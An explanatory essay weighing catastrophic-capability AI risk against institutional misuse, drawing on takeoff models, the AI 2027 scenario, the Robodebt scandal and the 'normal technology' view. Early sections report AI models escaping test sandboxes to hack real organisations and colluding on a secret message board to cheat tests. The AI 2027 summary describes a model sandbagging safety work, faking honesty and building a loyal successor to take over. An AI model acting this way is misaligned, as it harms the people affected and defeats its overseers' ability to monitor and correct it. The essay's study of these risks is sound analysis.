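# How forecasts of AI progress shape the choice between capability risk and institutional risk

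## The two priorities and the forecasts behind them

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about which risks should get attention first. Some would focus first on AI systems that outperform humans and may escape the control of the people who built them, which can be called the capability-centred priority. Others hold an institution-centred priority and would focus first on how companies, governments and other organisations use AI. These organisations already do harm through bad incentives or weak oversight, and they can repeat or enlarge that harm with AI.

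A person can hold either view and still think the other problem is real. The disagreement is about where the next researcher or grant should go, and people who disagree about that often disagree about the future too. Researchers call forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability "timelines". They call the period that follows "takeoff", meaning the time in which AI goes from doing the research humans do to being far beyond humans, or in which the world changes as a result.

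### A company that lost track of its models

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during evaluations (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three more break-ins, at three organisations it did not name. None of the three had noticed the break-ins.

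ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) gives the company's account. The models were doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model searches for secret information hidden in another network. Their instructions said the network was a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm running the tests. Older models kept hacking after finding evidence that they were on the internet, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

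The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) describes another problem at OpenAI, where a group of models began colluding that spring to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The models swapped notes on a secret message board they had set up, and staff did not notice for weeks.

This is mixed evidence of AI escaping human control. If Anthropic is right, its models were doing the task they had been given, and part of the fault was ordinary confusion between a company and its contractor. But the models could break into real organisations unaided, and Anthropic found out afterwards. Someone with the capability-centred priority asks how much harm the same lapse would do with a system much more capable than the people supervising it.

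### An agency that billed people for money they did not owe

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Before it began in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income claimants had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Each year, compliance officers picked about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely and reviewed them by hand. They contacted the claimant and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, asked the employer for details.

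Robodebt cut out most of this work. The software took the employer's figure for a period, often a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$19,500 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half. The average comes to A$750 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the person had no job and truthfully declared nothing. Unless the claimant went online and showed otherwise, the difference could become a debt. Claimants might need payslips from five years earlier, though the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left its compliance phone number off the letters.

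According to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which counts income fortnight by fortnight, as people receive it. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

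By then the press had reported many wrong debts and a suicide. Ministers defended the scheme for nearly three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, after considerable input from the department's employees, reported that the scheme's rules captured the law's requirements. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside debts because an average does not prove what someone actually earned, but the department corrected only those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings. It stopped using averages as the sole proof of a debt only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

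Hardly anyone would call this software AI, since it only matched two databases and did a division. That is much of why the case matters to people who put institutional risk first. The harm came from ministers who wanted savings, officials who hid legal advice and watchdogs who gave way, and it is hard to see how a more capable program with the same instructions would have fixed any of that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed institutional remedies. It recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that independent experts can examine them, and that it consider giving some body the power to audit such systems. This work needs lawyers and auditors, while keeping a capable model inside its test environment needs security engineers and people who study how models behave, so money for one does not automatically help with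 the other.

### Which forecast?

People use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean very different things, so no one can check a forecast like "AGI by 2030" until the term is defined. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by two groups of writers who disagree about most of the long-term future, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, at virtually everything. Many people use AGI to mean something less capable. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and writes at Planned Obsolescence, says that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind. That is partly why their timelines look short. It also makes the takeoff they expect look long, because milder AGI has further to go before it becomes superintelligence.

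At least three lengths of time get mixed up in these arguments:

- the time until AI can do the research that human scientists and engineers now do
- the time from that point to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans
- the time from either of those to changes that people outside AI companies can see, in physical technology or in the economy.

Someone can expect AGI soon and still think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Cotra suspects that this is now the usual position among people who are relaxed about AI catastrophe. A decade ago they might have said AGI was a century off. Many of them now accept a forecast of five or ten years, but they doubt that the world will look very different soon afterwards.

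To clarify the disagreement, she asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI could automate all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft in 2028. On the "fast takeoff" view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes. The resulting superintelligence then takes months at most to produce technologies that humans would have taken centuries to reach. On the "slow takeoff" view, AI also improves AI, but this loop requires automating factories and chip production too, so the change takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think that AI will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down.

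These forecasts are correlated. Cotra notes that a person who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science. So when two people disagree about priorities, it is hard to tell which of their forecasts is causing the disagreement.

### How "slow" came to mean two things

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about fast takeoff in an exchange known as the Foom Debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later set out a definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classifying takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

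*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the small model behind this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which the AI itself starts to supply most of that effort. If the effort then grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, or faster if recalcitrance falls. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The guide's author was not persuaded, and found the step before crossover the most contestable, because it was unclear why a single project would ever supply most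 of its own improvement when other projects draw so heavily on the rest of the world.

Four years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by world output rather than intelligence. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year it takes about 23 years. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of AGI before AGI itself, and that this version would already transform the world.

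A takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test could still be very abrupt. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output had doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a span four times as long. It found them only before 3,000 BC, where estimates of output are necessarily rough. A takeoff that failed the test would therefore break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years.

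The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with arithmetic. The example assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output starts at 100, and AI output triples every year, giving roughly 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years. Over the first four years the total goes from 101 to 200, which becomes a full doubling with slight growth in human output. In the fifth year it goes from 200 to 400. The takeoff counts as slow, yet within five years AI goes from about 1% to three quarters of the world economy.

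A definition of takeoff based on economic output is also of little use to someone who fears that an AI system could escape control while growth is still ordinary, because the economic figures would show no sign of the danger beforehand. This is one reason to specify what is taking off each time the term is used.

| Whose definition | What it measures | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days |
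| Christiano, 2018 | World output | A four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling | No four-year doubling comes first |
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Physical technology after AI automates science | Transformed within years | Superintelligence within months, then centuries of progress in months or less |

### Fast is not the same as sudden

A discontinuous takeoff is a sudden jump in ability, with few or no systems in between. Progress can also be continuous and very fast, passing through every intermediate level in a matter of months. Only some of those who put superhuman capability first expect a discontinuous takeoff, though people often attribute that view to all of them. The *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI companies automating their own research, states in Asterisk that it expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AI takes over AI research.

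The same events can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. In Cotra's fast scenario, AI ability would climb rapidly but continuously from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology would stay close to its old trend for much of that time and then advance sharply. Staff at an AI company might see this advance coming for months, while nearly everyone else experienced it as a jump.

### Diffusion, and the claim to be tested

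Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy and its institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to diffuse gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because adoption limits the pace more than capability does. They also think that building strong AGI would itself require feedback from real-world use, which would limit how fast anyone could build it. The gradual diffusion they expect is much slower than what Cotra or Christiano means by a "slow takeoff".

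The claim connecting these forecasts to the two priorities is that short timelines to AI that can do human research, together with a fast takeoff to superintelligence, favour the capability-centred priority, while gradual diffusion favours the institution-centred one. If the claim is right, people who come to share a forecast should move towards the same priority, and a person whose forecast changes a lot should at least reconsider where effort goes first. The claim would be in doubt if people with the same forecast regularly chose different priorities, or if people kept the same priorities after their forecasts moved by years.

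## The case for putting superhuman capability first

The argument for this priority begins inside AI companies, which are trying to hand AI research over to AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems take over more and more of AI research, and eventually all of it.
2. Each better system speeds up work on the next one, so progress accelerates.
3. Within months or a few years AI passes human experts in most fields, while laws and organisations are still adjusting to much weaker systems.
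4. If the most capable systems then have goals nobody intended, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

Someone who accepts this argument can still think Robodebt was a disgrace. But Australia eventually stopped the scheme and refunded the money, whereas after the fourth step there may be nobody able to stop the harm or undo it.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of the story. In its scenario, an imagined American company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. The scenario tracks the company's speed with a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast it finds better algorithms using AI to how fast it would without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

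| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good coder that needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top humans at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies organised like a company | 10 |
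| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

Algorithmic progress speeds up much less than the size of the AI workforce would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast because research needs more than code. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because about half of it normally comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at the old rate. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress therefore makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

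In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain can check the honesty of its AI model, Agent-4, only on a fairly narrow range of tasks. On other tasks, the training rewards answers that merely look honest. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence of sabotage when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as though it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials considers whether to stop using the model. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. By the end of December 2027, humans have probably lost their last realistic chance of staying in control, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

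This story includes plenty of institutional failure. OpenBrain had agreed to show its models to British government testers before deployment, but kept them uninformed by counting only outside releases as deployment. Someone who puts institutional risk first could easily cite the 6–4 vote as support, but the vote is fatal only because Agent-4 is already better than any human at AI research and also runs the company's cybersecurity. The same committee could have made the same mistake about a 2025 chatbot and reversed it the following week.

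A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent without showing that it is likely. The authors also wrote a second ending, in which humans stay in control, and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than they described. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, and they have revised them several times since. So the case depends on whether AI research would accelerate as the scenario describes.

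### How the loop works

Let S stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do, and let R stand for all the research done so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

and that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to S. The exponent r captures how well research pays off. Doubling R multiplies S by 2^r, so a low r means that good ideas get scarce quickly.

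Take r = 2. Software then doubles each time R grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If R starts at 1, the first doubling takes 0.41 units of research and the second takes 0.59. The second needs more research, but research now goes twice as fast, so it takes only 0.59 / (2 × 0.41), or about 71 per cent, as long. The same reasoning gives a rule for any r:

time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

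If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next four take about 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 and 1.5 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5 months. The tenth doubling, which makes the software about a thousand times better than at the start, comes shortly before month 20.

With r = 0.5, R has to quadruple for software to double. The second doubling needs four times as much research as the first, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. The first five doublings take 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, or fifteen and a half years in total. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months.

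*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the prediction of infinitely good software in month 21 comes from assuming that improvements feed back instantly. In practice an AI has to design, train and test its successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks is highly unlikely. A large training run can take three months or more today, but with r = 2 the fourth doubling would have to happen in about two months. Growth can still outpace any exponential without reaching infinity. If every generation took three months, one might double the quality of the software and the next quadruple it, and AI could pass human experts within a few generations.

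An r below 1 would not remove the danger either, because full automation would bring an initial jump. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that a company with such a system could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate the number at 20 million, given that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task lasting up to eight hours. The real figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, but frontier companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

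If this army initially made research ten times faster and r were 0.5, the first five doublings would take 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. AI would improve 32-fold in about nineteen months, and the slowdown would become obvious only then.

### Chips and experiments

So far the model includes only the chips needed to run the AI researchers. The researchers also need chips for experiments, and twenty million researchers would have to wait for them.

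If doubling the software makes research only 2^a times faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, doublings arrive at a steady pace without accelerating. If chips cap research speed, a is 0 and, with the same r, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. An r above 1 is therefore not enough for progress to accelerate if experiments slow research too much.

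It is an open question whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest it could not if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier. But they already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

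Forethought suggests a way round the problem: better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. This helps less than it first appears to, because better algorithms also make frontier runs more efficient. If an experiment must stay a fixed fraction of the frontier's size, the company gains nothing relative to what it needs. The workaround depends on small experiments being informative, which is the point in dispute.

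*AI 2027* accounts for the bottleneck in computing power for experiments. In its scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times faster than humans but speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times, mainly because of this bottleneck. It greatly slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but doesn't stop it.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson, and adds a new one.

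| Estimate by | What improved | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models, mainly in use | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

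Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1. The language-model figure looks the most relevant, and its whole range lies above 1, but it comes from years in which companies were also adding chips very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to better software may have come from the chips, which would make the estimate of r too high. They also say it might be too low, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and better tools for the model to use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive, but still treats self-accelerating growth as plausible enough to prepare for.

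To see what such values would mean, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76 per cent as long as the last. After about 17 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

That calculation implies, surprisingly, that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 2.6 times faster. Ord and Tadepalli both use the more usual assumption that the pace at most doubles, since researchers duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled, with r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion holds, but the timing is less certain than it looks.

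Tadepalli's more basic complaint is that these models treat a large enough crowd of weak researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could together outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

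Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon, here the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes on half of its attempts. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs humans. On this evidence, capability is well above its threshold of 1, at 3.45, while efficiency is barely above it, at 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only draw from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training.

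An r of 1.07 would count as an explosion by definition, but in the simple model it would be hard to notice, because the doublings would take 6 months, then 5.7, then 5.5. Years of progress would fit into months only if r were well above 1 or the jump at the start were large. Both are possible given current evidence, but neither has been established.

### What faster science would change

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that if the loop works and AI can do all the intellectual work of science, the level of danger depends largely on how fast physical technology then improves. She adds that people who seem to disagree about many separate risks are often disagreeing about how fast that will happen.

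In her fast scenario, a country with a six-month lead in AI might be centuries ahead in weapons and could probably impose its will on everyone else. A misaligned AI could design both a plague to kill people and the machines it would need to survive without them. Slowing down would be well worth it because it would give society a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

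In her slow scenario, the spread of automated factories gives people outside the companies some warning, and a lead in AI is less of an advantage. If science ran at ten times its old speed, a six-month lead would amount to five years of technological progress, which is a serious advantage but probably not enough for world domination. If there is no takeoff, and AI adds perhaps half a percentage point to economic growth, most of these fears no longer have a basis, and the harm organisations do with AI looks like a much larger share of the problem.

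This explains much of the disagreement about weapons and extinction, but less of the disagreement about who ends up in charge. In *AI 2027*, the AI gains control before physical technology has changed much, through office politics, lobbying, and advice so good that officials are unwilling to lose it. *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The robot factories come in 2028, after humans have lost control. So a person could expect physical technology to improve quite slowly and still put superhuman capability first.

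### Can the outside world hold it back?

Medicines need trials, factories take years to build and hospitals buy software slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits like these will keep AI's effects gradual even if AI research speeds up. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, responds to this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

The main reply from those who put superhuman capability first is that AI can speed up AI research without being widely adopted in places like hospitals. The adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and already use their latest models in their own research. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Factory building times and regulations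 become obstacles only afterwards, when superintelligence is available to work on them.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that critics look at the wrong adopters. A hospital that buys a sepsis-prediction tool holds meetings, pays millions and trains its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. This is decent evidence that AI can get into important work without an institution's approval, but weaker evidence that institutions will hand over the decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still the one treating the patient.

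Self-driving cars needed two decades of cautious practice on real roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades, and future AI may learn from far fewer examples. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles was unconvinced, commenting that learners seem to do most of the right things without instruction, perhaps because evolution has already supplied much of the skill. If so, how quickly teenagers learn is weaker evidence of what an AI could do.

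The team expects progress to be continuous but very fast, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still dangerous to ski. *AI 2027* makes a rougher comparison for the physical economy. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps superintelligent managers could get a robot economy to double in about a year too. But a car factory does not build other factories, and the scenario depends on robots that can build and supply the next generation of plants.

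I think these replies do better against regulators than against bottlenecks inside the data centre.

Training runs still take months, and good data may run short. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research can get around this shortage because a model can try a change and quickly measure whether it worked. In biology, feedback often comes from the real world, which is slower and more expensive. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it passes human experts in most other fields, which would give institutions more time than the third step of the argument allows.

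### What should come first

On this view, the first priority is alignment, the work of making AI systems have the goals their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on control, which means auditing and monitoring systems and limiting what they can reach. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because it buys time. But it compares relying on control against a much smarter AI to running an intelligence agency that has excellent computer security but never checks whether its staff are enemy spies. Timing also matters because AI systems will help build their successors, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

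Another priority is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents take Agent-2 in under two hours by copying about 4 per cent of it from each of 25 servers. The theft speeds up China's research and helps keep China close enough to OpenBrain that the company's committee is afraid to stop. Better security could therefore make caution easier later.

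The most drastic proposal is to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal its training recipe. Ord lists milder restrictions, such as a monthly limit on capability gains or compulsory pauses at set capability levels.

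Slow institution-building gets lower priority because it could come too late. A reform that takes five years to pass and enforce can't affect a loop that finishes in two. AI might also speed up the dangers more than the remedies. It could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. On this reasoning, a general power to audit government algorithms, like the one the Robodebt inquiry proposed, would have to wait.

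Some time-sensitive institutional work, aimed at a handful of companies, still ranks high. Chan and colleagues ask governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to consider placing outside auditors inside them. They also want emergency plans prepared in advance, because legal safeguards can take years to set up.

The AI Futures Project adds that problems such as bias and fairness already get most of the resources. By its count, papers on these problems outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, compared with perhaps 125 researchers working on extreme risks at all companies combined. The second figure is projected from a 2022 estimate, so the comparison is rough. It also doesn't show how much work each problem needs.

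Narayanan and Kapoor object that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this objection to the first months of Covid-19, when some people dismissed a pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. It argues that being unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. That is fair, but the same argument applies to many scares that proved unfounded, and it doesn't establish how much effort an uncertain danger deserves.

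The forecast matters more for deciding how drastic the response should be than for deciding whether to prepare. The AI Futures Project would start preparing even if the crisis were 25 or 50 years away, and wishes earlier generations had done the same about antibiotic resistance. But for a danger that distant, it argues only for "basic common-sense steps". Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause because they expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year.

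## The case for putting institutions first

Someone who expects the world to take decades to absorb AI has little reason to want an industry-wide pause, and may think one would do harm. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too. Both changed almost everything, but slowly and in ways that people and organisations decided.

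Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly base their priorities on their forecast. If AI is normal technology, they argue, discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. People and organisations cause these harms by using AI to advance their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms could end humanity, but still consider them extremely serious.

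### Where the time goes

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which forecasts of AI often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is people deciding to use the product, and diffusion follows as whole industries reorganise around it. In an example from Narayanan's slides, the language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps with it.

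The later stages are usually the slow ones. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and then they had to hire, train and manage people differently as well.

Suppose a technology takes two years to invent, three to become a reliable product and fifteen to reach most of the organisations that could use it. If AI made invention ten times faster, the total would fall from 20 years to 18.2. The numbers are made up, but they show why Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved.

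The sum is based on the later stages taking as long as they have in the past. AI that could build the product and help redesign the workplace would shorten those stages too. An AI company that uses a new model in its own research barely has to wait for them.

### High-stakes work

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let companies drive in more realistic conditions, which gave them better data, which improved the software. Unlike a chess program, though, a car that is still learning can kill someone, so companies could expand each round of testing only a little, and the process took them two decades.

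The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months. That is more about how much practice a future AI would need than about how long regulators would want to watch it before trusting it. The same caution applies to new drugs and economic policies, because testing them means experimenting on people. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn some jobs separately in each workplace.

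In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that AI agents with the same score of 70 per cent can differ greatly in reliability. One agent might get the same 70 per cent of tasks right every time, in which case a company can give it those tasks. Another might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, so a job with five such steps would come out right only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

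The team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can for now have any two of three properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, handling high-stakes work, and running without a human. He hopes reliability will keep improving, so this limit applies to what organisations can sensibly do today and may not hold in 2028.

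It also limits only organisations that care about mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point themselves about races to cut corners on safety. Cruise, which put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. When a car hits someone, the company operating it is easy to identify. Social media companies have faced much less pressure over their recommendation algorithms, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do.

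The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect depends on organisations suffering the consequences of their own errors. If those consequences fall on other people, a bad system can spread quickly.

### How Robodebt multiplied a bad decision

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can increase harm that an organisation was already inclined to do. The government made the errors, and people on benefits bore the consequences. The software was far simpler than modern AI, so the case can't show how a modern model would behave.

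The government wanted savings, and officials built that aim into the procedure by making claimants disprove the debts that averaging produced. Someone who had reported everything correctly but lost an old payslip could have to pay without any official deciding that they should.

A compliance officer who contacted a claimant or an employer might learn that the job had ended in December and close the file. Robodebt removed most of those conversations, along with the staff best placed to notice that the method was wrong or to refuse to apply it.

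The department sent notices 52 times as fast as it had once reviewed files. By late January 2017 it had used averaged income to raise debts against so many people that officers working at the old rate would have needed almost five years to review their files. The mistakes were also more uniform, because a single wrong rule fails everyone with irregular work in the same way, while individual officers misjudge different cases and some correct each other.

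The later refunds averaged roughly A$1,960 a person. That is a lot of money to someone on benefits, but it might not be worth a long dispute with the government, especially if they assume the computer is right.

It was also hard to say who was responsible. Ministers could point to a Cabinet proposal that never mentioned averaging, and the department could point to the ombudsman's report. Almost five years passed between the lawyers' first warning and the decision to stop relying on averages alone.

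Narayanan and Kapoor expect that requiring a person to approve every decision will fail as a remedy in most settings, because it either wastes the benefit of automation or leads the person to approve decisions without checking them. Fifty reviewers working 37.5 hours a week would have had under six minutes for each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, hardly enough time to phone an employer.

They prefer methods from safety engineering. Auditors can test a system before it goes live and at intervals afterwards. A "circuit breaker" can halt it automatically when some measure crosses a limit. A breaker on Robodebt might have stopped the notices once the tribunal overturned a certain share of the debts it reviewed. But the department would have had to install it, and the department was ignoring the tribunal.

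Modern AI could make this pattern better or worse. A language model can read payslips and write to employers, so it could restore some of the checks that Robodebt removed. But it could also let a department manage without many of the staff it still needed in 2016. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the city had not tested it enough. They also warn against moving too slowly, since people will ask commercial chatbots about tax and welfare rules if governments offer nothing.

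### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor answer fears about superintelligence by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. The danger, as they describe it, is that greater capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then escape human control.

People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can block the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that a very powerful AI will have acceptable goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would block it through control, by monitoring each system, limiting its access, and making its actions reversible where possible.

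Whether people can oversee AI depends on how far it could outperform them. Modern humans have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this account, AI is another tool, so the relevant comparison is between an AI acting alone and people using AI. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic systems and keep people in charge overall.

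The essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, particularly teams, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, its argument could be wrong. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would not need formal permission to gain power.

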